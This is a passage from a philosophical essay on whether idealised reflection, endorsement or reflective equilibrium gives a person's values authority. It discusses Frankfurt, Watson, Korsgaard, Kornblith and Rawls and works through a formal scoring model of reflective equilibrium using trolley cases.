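Jurjako later developed his view in a book, which the journal *Prolegomena* discussed in a 2026 symposium. His summary for the symposium, *Précis of the Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (Jurjako, 2026), explains reasons by what rational agents would do or want. He leaves open what rationality amounts to in a given context and whose conception of it is decisive, and expects individual reasoning and negotiation between people to shape the answer. He also allows that a rational person might ignore the reasons other rational people endorse without having missed any fact, though if that person were stubborn and powerless, he probably wouldn't live long. This resembles Kauppinen's appeal to trouble and shows a limit of it, because a stubborn person with enough power could do very well.

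In *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, Sun (2026) agrees with Jurjako that reasons depend on our responses but doubts both of the answers to Enoch in Jurjako's book. One of them, a revisionary answer, concedes that people ordinarily think of moral reasons as independent of anyone's concerns, and recommends replacing that concept with a mind-dependent one. Sun asks why we should then keep a concept of moral reasons at all. He suggests that we needed it to say that some things matter regardless of what anyone wants. If nothing matters in that way, the idea of a reason to pursue what one wants may be enough.

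The other answer is that ordinary thought was never firmly realist. In the studies that support this, researchers typically describe two people who disagree about a moral question and ask participants whether both could be right. Some say yes, which could mean that they think moral truth depends on minds. But Sun points out that they may only mean that an act can be wrong in one situation and permissible in another, which realists also believe. He adds that participants are more likely to say that someone must be mistaken when the act is serious, such as robbing a bank. An act's seriousness has no bearing on whether morality depends on minds, so he suspects that participants are answering a different question.

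Sun's objection to revision is strongest for morality. Few people think that one flavour of ice cream is better for them regardless of what they like, so a subjectivist about tastes has little to revise. The altruist's question lies between morality and taste. She believes that strangers matter whether or not she cares about them, so she would have to give up part of what she believes to accept a theory on which their importance depends on what she would come to care about.

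### Choosing the procedure without consulting the person

A subjectivist who has found a reason to idealise must still say which procedure determines a person's values. She can choose the procedure without asking what the person thinks of it. The natural choice is full information, because no later discovery could make a fully informed person wish they had chosen differently.

But full information may leave much undecided, as it did for the brothers who disagreed about their cousin. Many subjectivists accept Hume's view that facts alone can't determine what we should want for its own sake. If a few facts can't, it is hard to see why all of them could. Learning them all may change what a person wants, but the subjectivist then has to explain why that change has authority.

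A being that knew everything would also need a mind vastly larger than ours, with concepts we lack. Suppose such a successor to the retired couple tells them to spend their savings on arranging gravel, and admits that it can't explain to them why this is so good. It may have seen something wonderful that they can't see, or it may just have developed different tastes. The fact that it developed from them doesn't settle which. We could imagine a dog developing into an equally vast mind, but nobody deciding whether to put an old dog down would ask what that mind wanted.

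The widow's case raises a different difficulty. Her idealised self would be fully informed, so it would learn about her husband before considering whether she should know. It might still advise the actual widow to remain ignorant, but it would do so while having feelings about him that she has taken care to avoid.

Each added requirement involves more choices. Requiring calm needs a defence, as it did in the case of the man under the boulder. If the ideal person has to balance simple principles against her intuitions about cases, someone must decide how much simplicity counts. Physicists can defend a preference for simple theories because such theories have often turned out to be accurate when their predictions were compared with measurements. A subjectivist can't defend simplicity in the same way, because she believes there is nothing comparable to measure in the case of values. She could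 also imagine many copies of the person debating and then voting, but she would have to choose the rules for both. Each choice may be sensible, but it probably depends on what the chooser already cares about.

### Letting the person choose the procedure

The alternative is to use whatever procedure the person trusts. Connie Rosati's "two-tier internalism", as Sobel describes it, does this by looking to the desires we would have under conditions we find authoritative, at least when we are sober and aware. On this view, calm counts for a particular person because she trusts her calm judgements. The view also fits the argument from her own standards.

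People disagree with themselves about how to reflect, just as they do about what to value. A woman may trust long solitary thought on some days and conversation with friends on others. She can't use the best procedure to choose between them, because she doesn't yet know which procedure is best.

The cousins planning their holiday could also vote on which voting method to use. The coast wins if they count only first choices, and the mountains win if they compare the places in pairs. The three who prefer the coast would choose to count first choices. The other four all prefer the mountains to the coast, so they would choose to compare in pairs. The vote on methods would come out four to three, just as the vote between the mountains and the coast does. Once people know which result each procedure gives, their opinions of the procedures may simply repeat their opinions of the results.

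Perhaps a person has an implicit method for working out her values that we could carry to its conclusion, as we could finish a sum she had begun. But how she would go about it might depend on the weather, what she had for breakfast or which friend rang first. We would have to decide which of these variations belong to her method and which are interference. We could ask her, but her answer might vary in the same way.

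Even if she always favours the same procedure, it isn't obvious why her attitudes about procedures should overrule her other attitudes. The same difficulty arises for desires about desires. Suppose she trusts a certain way of reflecting and then learns that it would make her stop caring about her friends. She could give up her friends, or she could conclude that the procedure is flawed. If her trust gives the procedure its authority, her doubts should be able to weaken that authority. A theory that uses her present preferences about procedures to fix the procedure treats the judgement she has begun to doubt as beyond error.

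Some people also trust terrible procedures for reflection. A sect member may believe that the proper way to reflect is to read only the founder's books. His idealised self would then know little beyond what those books contain. Most people would say that he wouldn't trust this procedure if he knew more, but then they are no longer relying on his actual attitudes.

### Letting the idealised person choose the procedure

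If the right idealisation procedure is the one a person would choose after idealisation, we have to say which procedure idealises her. The answer seems to be the one she would choose after idealisation, which is circular. A subjectivist might try to break the circle by requiring that someone who had gone through the procedure would choose it.

Far too many procedures pass this test. Suppose that several procedures would each leave a person with different values, and that after going through one, she judges them all by how well the values they produce serve the values she now has. By that standard, it will usually be hard to improve on having exactly the values she now has, so she will choose the procedure she went through. The same is true whichever procedure she went through, so the test excludes none of them.

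For the same reason, self-approval is poor evidence even if there is an independent truth. Suppose that exactly one of ten procedures leads to the right values, that each is equally likely to be the one, and that all ten would approve of themselves. When we learn that a particular procedure does, the probability that it is the right one is

(1 × 0.1) / (1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) = 0.1,

which is what it was before. The sect member, having read the founder's books, thinks that everyone should read them. The egoist is glad she read the novel, although she may hope that her generous friends never do. Someone who could brainwash a person into any set of values could probably also make her see the brainwashing as the moment she came to her senses.

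Some procedures would fail the test of whether a person who has used them would choose them again. A man who spends ten years working out how to live may decide that spontaneity matters most, and tell others not to waste their time as he did. His conclusion may be right even though he wouldn't choose the procedure again. Passing the test can mean more if a procedure had a serious chance of failing, for instance because it includes a long and fair hearing of its critics. But then the hearing is our main reason to trust the result, and we would have to explain what makes a hearing fair.

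Combining actual and idealised attitudes might be an improvement, but it leaves open how much idealisation is enough. We could start with a procedure the person trusts now and add checks. For example, ten copies of her could think for a thousand years, and ten more could review each step for another thousand. The reviewers could also make mistakes, so we might add reviewers for the reviewers, or use a hundred copies or a million years. Wherever we stop, a longer process might have corrected something. Beyond some point, more checking might never change the answer, but we can only hope that reflection works this way, because adding checks doesn't guarantee it.

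Someone who only wants good advice needs a process of reflection that is better than her present judgement, and she can stop when more checking no longer seems worth the trouble. A subjectivist who says that the result of reflection makes things valuable must also say which process does this, and why a slightly longer one would not do it instead. She could also treat her possible future selves as advisers and choose which to follow, but then none of them has authority over her merely because reflection would produce it.

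## Whether endorsing a value on reflection gives it authority

A person can consider her own desires and approve or disapprove of them without appealing to an ideal self. She endorses a value if, when she considers it, she approves of it or of how she came to hold it. Several philosophers think that endorsement gives a value its authority. If they are right, the choice among ideal procedures matters less, because she already has a way to tell which values should govern her.

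### Frankfurt's addicts

The best-known account of this kind is in Harry Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not to have some other desire. Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug so that he can understand them better, but who has no wish to take it. Frankfurt is more interested in what he calls second-order volitions, which people have when they want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

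Frankfurt compares three addicts who have the same bodily need and can't resist it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he gives in, he can say that the craving moved him against his will, even though it was his own craving. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. He may reason well about where to find a dealer, but he never asks whether he wants to act on the desires that move him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. He couldn't have abstained, but Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug freely, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on.

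Frankfurt was writing about freedom and what it is to be a person, and left open what is worth wanting. But his account seems to show which desires are most truly a person's own. The unwilling addict sides with his desire to abstain, which makes that desire more truly his own than his desire for the drug. If people should act on the desires that are most truly their own, then endorsing a desire gives it authority.

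### Why a desire about a desire should win

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why a second-order volition should have special standing. It is only a desire, so adding it to a conflict adds another contender without favouring any of them. A person might be a wanton about her second-order desires, not caring which of them wins. If she needs a third-order desire to back one of them, the same question arises about that desire.

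Frankfurt had seen the difficulty and replied that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, he can properly refuse to ask whether he wants to want that. Watson finds this either arbitrary or an admission that orders of desire aren't what matters. If commitment is what ends the series of higher-order desires, the man can simply commit himself to his work without forming any desires about his desires.

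Frankfurt makes the problem worse in a footnote. He allows that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake, and says that they express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. Suppose a man has loved brass bands since he was a boy. A new acquaintance sneers at them, and for a week he wishes he didn't love them. It is hard to see why that wish should outrank his lifelong love merely because the wish is about the love.

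A person can also end a conflict between a higher-order and a lower-order desire by giving up the higher-order one. Watson describes a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no reason to act on them. He might lose the inclinations, or he might come to think that he needed to get rid of his disgust at them instead. Either change would leave him at peace with himself. A rule that higher-order desires always take priority would favour losing the inclinations for as long as the disgust lasted, whatever had caused it.

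A higher-order desire often should override the first-order desire it conflicts with. The unwilling addict wants to be free of his craving because he has seen what the drug does to his health and his family, and the craving isn't based on any of that. His wish has authority because it is based on those effects, but a first-order desire can be based on them too. An addict who simply wants to be sober at his daughter's wedding has thought about her, and needn't have thought about his own desires.

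Watson instead distinguishes valuing from desiring. A mother who feels a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath gives the act no value at all, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, in a cool and honest moment, make for a good and defensible life. They mostly concern what to do, and she may come to value things she had never wanted before. On this account, an addict's craving lacks authority for him because he sees no value in taking the drug, which is a better explanation than Frankfurt's hierarchy gives.

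Watson adds that a person can disown some of her values only from the standpoint of her other values. If she disowned them all, she would have no standpoint left. This is a good reason to think she must rely on her values in general, but it doesn't show which ones she should rely on when they change. Before reading the novel, the altruist judges it by her concern for strangers, and afterwards she judges her donations by her concern for herself. Watson warns that some desires affect a person's judgement only while they last, so he looks to what people judge in cool moments. But the altruist is still cool after she has become an egoist. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson grants that brainwashing and indoctrination raise problems that neither Frankfurt's account nor his own resolves.

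### Korsgaard's test

Korsgaard gives endorsement a larger role in *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), lectures she expanded into a book in 1996. She asks what justifies the demands morality makes on us, and begins with a difference between people and other animals. Other animals attend to the world and their desires move them, but a person can also attend to a desire itself, and then she has to decide whether to act on it.

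1. A person can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it.
2. While she is asking, the mere fact that she has the desire doesn't settle the question, so she needs a reason.
3. For a desire to give her a reason is for it to survive her reflection.
4. She can decide what survives only by applying some principle that she regards as her own.
5. So the principles she endorses on reflection have authority over what she does.

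The principle expresses what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. She may think of herself as a mother, a Quaker and a psychiatrist. As a psychiatrist she has reason to listen to a patient's secrets and an obligation not to repeat them, because repeating them would go against who she takes herself to be.

This suggests an answer to Watson's question. Korsgaard says that to someone who is deliberating, it is as if she herself were something over and above all her desires and chose among them, though from outside her choice may look like a struggle that the strongest desire wins. Her endorsement is then her decision about the competing desires and isn't one of them. Korsgaard also distinguishes the authority of reflection from its power. People often fail to do what they have decided, but they then punish themselves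 with guilt and regret, which they would have no cause to do if the decision were merely a desire that had lost.

Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, a comment published with Korsgaard's lectures, asks why the reflective self must decide anything, when it could just watch what the rest of the person believes and does. He also asks why it must decide on the basis of reasons, which have to be general, and how it determines what those reasons are. The lectures contain a reply about generality. Korsgaard thinks a person can't really be a wanton, because someone who acts on each desire as it comes is treating the desire of the moment as a reason, which is a principle, though a poor one. A critic may doubt that everyone who gives in to a craving has adopted a policy of giving in.

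Others dislike the image of stepping back. Pendlebury (2025), in *The Kantian's Desire*, reports that they think it makes desires look like alien forces, and they can't see how a mere push could count even provisionally in favour of doing anything. Many instead see desires as products of reason, rather like judgements with feelings attached. Pendlebury finds another possibility in Kant, for whom every human being has her own happiness as an end, and happiness consists in satisfying her inclinations in a way that fits together over her whole life. If she suddenly feels like a swim, the wish matters to her because satisfying such wishes is part of her happiness, whether or not reason produced it. This explains why a desire deserves consideration, but a shrewd egoist also makes her inclinations fit together. On Pendlebury's reading of Kant, the egoist ignores the moral law, which further restricts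 the ends she may adopt.

Realists will reject the claim that surviving reflection is what makes something a reason. They can agree that good reasons tend to survive reflection, but say they survive because they were already good reasons. Korsgaard replies that realists rule out further questions exactly where we want to ask one, by positing things we believe in only if we are already confident that morality's claims are justified. In her own account, the questions end with the authority of a person's own mind, which she says is beyond question. But people do question the principles and identities they live by. A soldier can step back from his wish to desert and decide that a soldier stays at his post. He can then ask whether to go on thinking of himself as a soldier.

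Korsgaard acknowledges that the argument so far doesn't settle which identity a person should have. Someone who sees herself as the steward of her own interests will be an egoist. Someone who sees herself as a citizen of what Kant called the Kingdom of Ends, a community of all rational beings, will act only on principles that all of them could agree to act on together. The altruist roughly fits the second description before the novel and the first after it. Both times, she steps back, applies a principle she regards as her own, and finds that her way of life meets it. Korsgaard goes on to argue that we have obligations to humanity as such. If that argument succeeds, the altruist has an answer to the novel, but the answer depends on the value of humanity and would hold even for an egoist who didn't endorse that value.

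### Kornblith's regress

In *On Reflection* (2012), Hilary Kornblith argues that philosophers in many areas wrongly rely on reflection to correct the faults of unreflective thought. For example, people often believe things on poor grounds, so philosophers tell them to step back and check. Kornblith objects that the checking may be unreliable too, and says psychology provides good evidence that it often is.

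He also thinks the demand for checking can't be met. Suppose that a belief is justified only if the person has reflected and judged that she holds it for good reasons. If this judgement, which is itself a belief, must be checked in the same way, she must form a third belief about the second, then a fourth about the third, and she will never finish. If it needn't be, some beliefs are justified without reflection, and we need to know why the original belief couldn't be one of them. The same regress could arise for values. If a desire has no authority until the person endorses it, we can ask what gives the endorsement authority.

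According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kornblith's later book *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise* calls reflection on one's beliefs "a mixed bag". He thinks some of its mechanisms act as "yes-men", which make us more confident without making us more reliable. Suppose a manager likes a job candidate because he reminds her of herself. She asks herself whether she is being fair, remembers his excellent references, and feels surer than before, though she would have found something good to remember about almost anyone she liked.

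The kind of checking matters a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 70% of a person's first judgements are right, and she then reflects on each one and approves or rejects it.

| Share of right judgements she approves | Share of wrong judgements she approves | Chance that a judgement she approves is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 88% |
| 90% | 90% | 70% |
| 30% | 90% | 44% |

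In the top row, her reflection is fallible but useful. So Kornblith's point about unreliability doesn't show that checking is worthless, and the regress is a problem only for those who say that nothing counts until reflection has approved it. But reflection is useful here because it tells right judgements from wrong ones, and being second-order doesn't make it any better at this. In the middle row, it approves her judgements whether they are right or wrong. In the bottom row, she would do better to trust her first thoughts. If no judgement of value is right independently of her approval, the table can't be filled in, and a defender of endorsement has to explain its authority by something other than its accuracy.

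*Reflection On*, a response to Kornblith, defends a role for reflection in the theory of epistemic justification, which asks what entitles people to their beliefs. One way to give reflection this role without a regress is to say that a justified belief is one that would survive reflection, whether or not anyone reflects on it. Applied to values, this replaces actual endorsement with hypothetical endorsement, and we again have to say what sort of reflection would count.

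Another reply is that people can also reflect with others. A colleague might ask the manager why she never rang the other candidates' referees. Such questions can reveal mistakes that a person would keep missing on her own, provided her colleagues don't share her prejudices.

Korsgaard could also say that she never recommended reflection for its reliability. Someone who is asking what to do can't leave the question to her unreflective desires without deciding to, and making that decision is already reflecting. This seems right, but a defender of reflection's authority needs more. The fact that someone has to reflect gives her no reason to think that reflection will lead her to the right values.

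### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck, a white boy who has run away from his violent father, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they near free territory, Jim talks of buying his wife and children, or getting someone to steal them if their owner won't sell. Huck is appalled. He thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. He decides to turn Jim in, feels better at once, and paddles off to do it. But when two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he says white and lets them think there is smallpox on board. Afterwards he is ashamed because he thinks he was too weak to do right.

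Arpaly's (2002) *Moral Worth* begins with Emma Bovary, who is in some ways Huck's opposite. She sews for the poor and sends wood to women in childbirth, but her author doesn't admire her for it. A person can do the right thing without deserving credit. On Arpaly's account, Huck deserves credit because he responds to moral reasons, though he doesn't recognise them as such. According to Metapsychology's review of her later book, *Unprincipled Virtue*, she also thinks it can be rational as well as moral to act against one's "best" judgement, at least when that judgement rests on ignorance or bias. Huck has learned from weeks on the raft that Jim is kind to him and misses his children. This stops him when the men ask their question, though he would never offer it as an argument.

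If Arpaly is right, Huck is an awkward case for anyone who thinks endorsement settles which motives have authority. In Frankfurt's terms he resembles the unwilling addict, because he wants his sense of duty to move him but is moved by a desire he disapproves of. Watson's account doesn't handle the case much better. He says that attitudes people merely absorb from their surroundings, such as an aversion to divorce in someone who sees no justification for staying married, needn't be among their values. But Huck does see a justification for returning Jim, and in a cool moment he would give it. He also fits Korsgaard's description of people who defy their own verdicts, at least at first, since he climbs back onto the raft feeling guilty. His guilt shows that he mistakenly takes the verdict to have authority.

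A defender of idealised reflection can reply that Huck reflected badly. He accepted without question what the adults around him taught, that one person can own another, and reasoned correctly from it, so his conclusion is no better than that teaching. He also gave no weight to what he knew of Jim, except to be shocked by it. More knowledge and a fairer hearing for both sides would have led him to give up the rule about property and keep his friendship with Jim.

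This is a good defence of idealised reflection against the charge that people's actual reflection can go wrong. But it gives up the claim that endorsement itself confers authority, because Huck sincerely endorsed the rule. Its defenders also need to explain what was wrong with his reflection without simply pointing to its result. Huck already knew the most important facts about Jim, and he might have made his attitudes more consistent by hardening his heart, as many slaveholders did towards people they owned and knew very well. A realist can say that Huck's affection responded to something real and his principle didn't. A subjectivist has to find the difference in Huck himself, perhaps in how much of what he cares about he would have to abandon if he gave Jim up.

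Sliwa (2015), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, challenges Arpaly on a different point. She argues that an act has moral worth only if it comes from both a concern to do what is right and knowledge that the act is right. On this view, Huck earns credit for the lie only if he somehow knew it was right while believing it was wrong. This affects how much we should admire him, but someone who thinks he deserves no credit can still be glad he didn't follow his conscience.

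### Agreement within a person

Endorsing a value on reflection checks whether it is consistent with one's other values, much as double-entry bookkeeping checks a shopkeeper's accounts. She enters every sale in two places. If the totals differ, she knows she has made a mistake, but not which record to correct. Matching totals don't rule out an invented sale, which balances as well as a real one. Similarly, the conflict between Huck Finn's affection for Jim and his principles gives him reason to think again, but doesn't show which to change. He notices that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and decides to do whatever comes handiest from now on.

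It is good for a person to endorse her own values. The unwilling addict's life is worse because he is in conflict with himself, and a woman who endorses her aims can make plans and expect to keep them. Her friends also have some reason to help her pursue those aims, which they wouldn't have if she disowned them. All of this is as true of the egoist in April as it was of the altruist in March. Each approves of her own values, but we can't learn from her approval what reasons support them. To find out, she would have to examine her grounds for approving and compare them with her other convictions, accepting that she might have to revise any of them.

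## Reflective equilibrium and whether it leads to one result

Philosophers call this kind of mutual revision the method of reflective equilibrium. Unlike most accounts of idealised reflection, it describes something a person can actually begin. Nelson Goodman proposed it for logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954). He argued that we justify rules of inference by bringing them into agreement with the particular inferences we accept, changing a rule or an inference when they conflict. John Rawls named the method and applied it to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and it has since become the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

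### How the method works

A person starts with her considered judgements. For Rawls, these are the moral judgements she makes when she is able to judge well, is in suitable circumstances and wants to get the answer right. A father who has just heard that a drunk driver injured his daughter may have strong views about sentencing, but they don't qualify because he is upset and has a stake in the matter. Rawls also excludes hesitant judgements. David Lewis would have allowed any opinion as a starting point. Considered judgements may concern a single case or be as general as the judgement that everyone's interests count equally.

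To reach reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that account for her judgements and extend to new cases. Suppose she thinks that she should repay a loan, keep a friend's secret and help her neighbour move house as agreed. She adopts the principle that people must always keep their promises. On her way to a lunch she has promised to attend, she passes a road accident and judges that she should stop and help, so she amends the principle to allow exceptions when someone's life or health is at stake. Later she remembers promising her grandfather to look after his grave, which she has neglected for years on the grounds that he will never know. Her principle makes no exception for promises to the dead, and it now seems so convincing that she decides she was wrong to neglect the grave. She is in reflective equilibrium when, after revisions of both kinds, her principles and judgements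 agree.

In the narrow form of the method, she looks for principles that fit her initial judgements and changes only the few judgements that conflict with them. Rawls and Norman Daniels, who developed the method further, prefer a wide form, in which she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, such as theories of psychology or of what makes someone the same person over time. She would have to consider the view that promises matter only for their effects, and the view that nobody can wrong the dead. Nobody could consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument, so Rawls treated wide reflective equilibrium as an ideal to approach. The beliefs someone would hold on reaching it are therefore as hypothetical as the advice of Railton's A+.

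Facts can also upset an equilibrium. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, their introduction to a collection of papers on the method, describe an example from Manuel Cordes. British law had a principle against reopening cases a court had already decided. When DNA testing arrived, the principle clashed with what people thought about particular cases, and the principle gave way.

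Daniels adds that background theories need some support of their own. If the woman believes that the dead have interests only because she feels she ought to tend the grave, that belief fits her principle well but gives it no support beyond what the feeling already provides.

### Whether starting judgements keep any priority

Philosophers disagree about how much a person's first judgements should count once she begins revising her views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Catherine Elgin gives them a presumption in their favour, so nobody should abandon them without a reason. She worries that a set of beliefs might fit together only because its owner has ignored whatever didn't fit. Judgements formed before someone had a theory to protect are some safeguard against this. Michael DePaul gives first judgements no such priority. He points out that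 people undergo moral conversions, for example after reading Marx or Nietzsche, and may end up with an outlook that breaks with their old one. He thinks the method should allow for this.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards the remaining disagreement as small. Elgin accepts that considerations with no initial standing sometimes overturn a starting judgement, and Rawls called even our firmest convictions provisional fixed points. But the disagreement matters to the altruist who reads the novel. DePaul's version of the method permits her conversion to egoism. Under Elgin's version, she should keep her concern for strangers unless she finds a reason to give it up, but the method doesn't settle whether the novel has given her one. Elgin's presumption also protects whatever she happens to believe when she begins, so if she took up the method only after reading the novel, it would protect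 her egoism.

Both positions have a drawback. If starting judgements are given a lot of weight, people who start with different views will tend to keep them. Richard Brandt complained that the method seemed to be no more than "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". If starting judgements are given little weight, a person can move a long way from her prejudices, but her final views may depend more on which arguments she happens to meet and when.

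### Bad starting points

In "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue that people can follow the method of reflective equilibrium faultlessly and still end up with monstrous views.

1. A person could judge, calmly and confidently and with nothing to gain, that morality requires people to kill at random now and then.
2. She could revise her judgements and principles reasonably and still hold this view in equilibrium.
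3. If reaching reflective equilibrium were enough to justify a moral view, she would be justified in holding this one.
4. She would not be justified in holding it.
5. So reaching reflective equilibrium isn't enough.

One remedy is to admit only starting judgements that the person is already justified in holding. Most defenders of the method reject this because they think people should decide during the process which judgements are justified, while considering all the relevant theories. T. M. Scanlon thinks the justification comes from the process itself, in which people identify their judgements, learn more about them and perhaps change them. A woman who believes in random killing would have to reconcile this with her views about suffering and her own wish not to be killed. Most such people would probably change their minds, but the argument still holds if even one doesn't.

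Carl Knight compares the woman to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, who may follow scientific procedure and still reach absurd conclusions. We don't usually blame the procedure for this. The comparison is fair, but it implies that the procedure is not always enough. It also suits realists better than subjectivists. The creationist is wrong about fossils, which exist whatever he believes, but subjectivists don't think there are any such independent facts for the woman to be wrong about. Yuri Cath suggests instead that it may not be unreasonable for people with such different starting points to reach conclusions that strike us as perverse. Subjectivists can accept this if they are willing to say the same of the man who wants above all to count blades of grass.

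Good starting points don't guarantee good results either. McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, points out that Rawls asks people only to make their revisions with conviction and to stand by the consequences. McPherson imagines Joe, who notices that his judgements about capital punishment conflict and responds by forming a new belief about the moral value of art, which he thinks is reasonable. Some real people endorse the gambler's fallacy, believing for example that black is due after a long run of red, and a sound argument against it may not move them. A defender of the method can require that revisions be reasonable, but she then has to explain what makes them so, and that explanation, more than the method itself, may determine which results are justified.

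### The order of revisions

McPherson also objects to the idea that there is one set of beliefs a person would hold in wide reflective equilibrium. To reach it, someone would have to consider all the reasonable arguments, which could be taken in a vast number of orders. If different orders would lead them to different principles, there are only facts about what they would believe after following a particular order. McPherson thinks the order probably would make a difference, partly because psychologists have found that people judge some pairs of moral cases differently depending on which they see first.

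Daniel Bonevac's "Reflection without Equilibrium" (2004) uses formal theories of belief revision to raise the problem. McPherson cites it to support the claim that revision rules which avoid path dependence usually have other faults. For example, suppose someone accepts every attractive principle she meets unless it contradicts one she already holds. If two attractive principles contradict each other, she will keep whichever she meets first. She could avoid this by waiting until she has met both and then rejecting both, but the conflict requires her to give up only one. She could instead always keep the shorter one, which would give the same result in either order, but a principle's length is a poor guide to its merits.

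Rawls acknowledged that the course of reflection might affect where a person ends up, but he set the question aside, describing the method as "a kind of psychology" that doesn't presuppose objective moral truths. Scanlon says that when two careful people disagree, they should retrace their steps to find out whether they began with different judgements, considered different principles or settled some conflict differently. If they discover that one of them made a worse decision, she can revise it. If they find no fault in either, Scanlon is willing to say that both views are equally justified, which he considers no less objective than saying that one is better justified. This is a reasonable answer for two people, but it doesn't help one person who could reach either of two equilibria decide which to live by.

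In his contribution to the 2025 collection, Folke Tersman argues that if someone equally competent rejects one of our judgements, we can no longer treat it as a considered judgement and shouldn't start from it. By this standard, the two brothers would both set aside their views about reporting their cousin. They would then be less likely to reach radically different results, but Tersman admits that they would have fewer judgements to guide them, and so more choices that nothing settles.

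It is hard to say how serious any of this is while the method is so loosely described. McPherson complains that it includes every dispute about how to do ethics, since people using it must consider all reasonable arguments, including arguments against trusting their considered judgements. Scanlon largely agrees but denies that the method is empty, because those using it may not certify any class of judgements in advance or leave out any class of considered judgements. Even so, "adjust your principles and judgements until they fit" leaves much of the process unspecified, as "a fair vote" did in the cousins' election.

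### A formal model

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, replaced the loose description with a model that a computer can run. The model contains N sentences about a topic and a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. A person can accept, reject or leave open each sentence. Her commitments, C, are the sentences she accepts, and rejecting a sentence counts as accepting its negation. Her initial commitments are C₀. Her theory, T, is a set of principles taken from the same N sentences, and its content is everything that follows from those principles, including the principles themselves.

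Three scores measure how good her position is, and each has a maximum of 1. Account measures how well the theory fits her commitments:

A = 1 − (a/N)²

Here a is a count of misfits. It goes up by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each sentence in the theory's content on which she has taken no stand. Systematicity rewards theories that get a lot out of a few principles:

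S = 1 − ((p − 1)/m)²

where p is the number of principles and m the number of sentences in the theory's content. Faithfulness measures how much of her starting position survives:

F = 1 − (f/N)²

where f is the number of starting commitments that she has dropped or reversed. Adding new ones costs nothing. The overall score is a weighted sum,

Z = α_A·A + α_S·S + α_F·F

with weights that add up to 1.

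She begins by choosing the theory that gives the highest overall score with her starting commitments. She then keeps this theory fixed and chooses the commitments that give the highest score with it. She alternates between these two steps until neither changes anything. If several options tie for best, she keeps her present one if it is among them and otherwise chooses at random. The process always ends, because no step lowers the score and the number of possible positions is finite. She is in full reflective equilibrium if no other combination of theory and commitments would score higher and her commitments are exactly the content of her theory.

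A small example uses cases from the debate about runaway trolleys:

- *Judge*: A judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages from rioters.
- *Switch*: A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- *Bridge*: A bystander must not push a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save five workmen.
- *Rule*: A person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

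*Rule* implies *Judge* and *Bridge* and contradicts *Switch*. Suppose a woman starts by accepting *Judge*, *Switch* and *Bridge* and has no opinion about *Rule*. Suppose also that the weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

If she takes *Rule* as her theory, it contradicts one of her commitments, which adds 1 to the count of misfits. She has also taken no stand on *Rule* itself, which adds 0.3. Account is therefore 1 − (1.3/4)² ≈ 0.894. Systematicity is 1 because there is only one principle, and faithfulness is 1 because she hasn't changed any commitments yet. The table compares this theory with two others.

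| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rule* | 0.894 | 1 | 0.942 |
| *Judge*, *Switch* and *Bridge* | 0.994 | 0.75 | 0.909 |
| *Judge* and *Switch* | 0.894 | 0.889 | 0.903 |

*Rule* scores highest, so she now adjusts her commitments to it. If she accepts *Rule* and keeps *Switch*, she scores 0.966. If she rejects *Switch* instead, account rises to 1, faithfulness falls to 1 − (1/4)² ≈ 0.938, and she scores 0.994. She therefore decides that the bystander may not divert the trolley. This is a full equilibrium because another round changes nothing, no other combination scores higher, and her commitments match the content of her theory.

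She reverses *Switch*, a judgement she was sure of, because at these weights doing so loses only about 0.006 in weighted faithfulness, while a theory that merely listed her three judgements would lose about 0.088 in weighted systematicity. If we change the weights to 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40, she keeps all three judgements and rejects *Rule*. That position scores 0.988, against 0.975 for the one she reached before, and it is also a full equilibrium. In this model, the dispute between Elgin and DePaul is largely about how big α_F should be. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method itself fixes the weights, whether they vary with the topic, or whether each person may choose her own. They note that in the last case the method would give little specific guidance and might seem arbitrary.

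Fixing the weights still doesn't guarantee a single result. In another of their examples, principle P implies *a*, *b* and *c* and contradicts *d*, while principle Q implies *c*, *d* and *e* and contradicts *b*. Someone starts by accepting all five sentences, *a* to *e*. She can organise the first three under P or the last three under Q, but not both, because the principles are incompatible. The two positions score equally well, so a random choice decides whether she ends up accepting *b* and rejecting *d* or the reverse, even though her starting point, information and standards are the same either way. If she had started out rejecting *d*, there would have been no tie and she would have chosen P.

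### How often the model gives a single result

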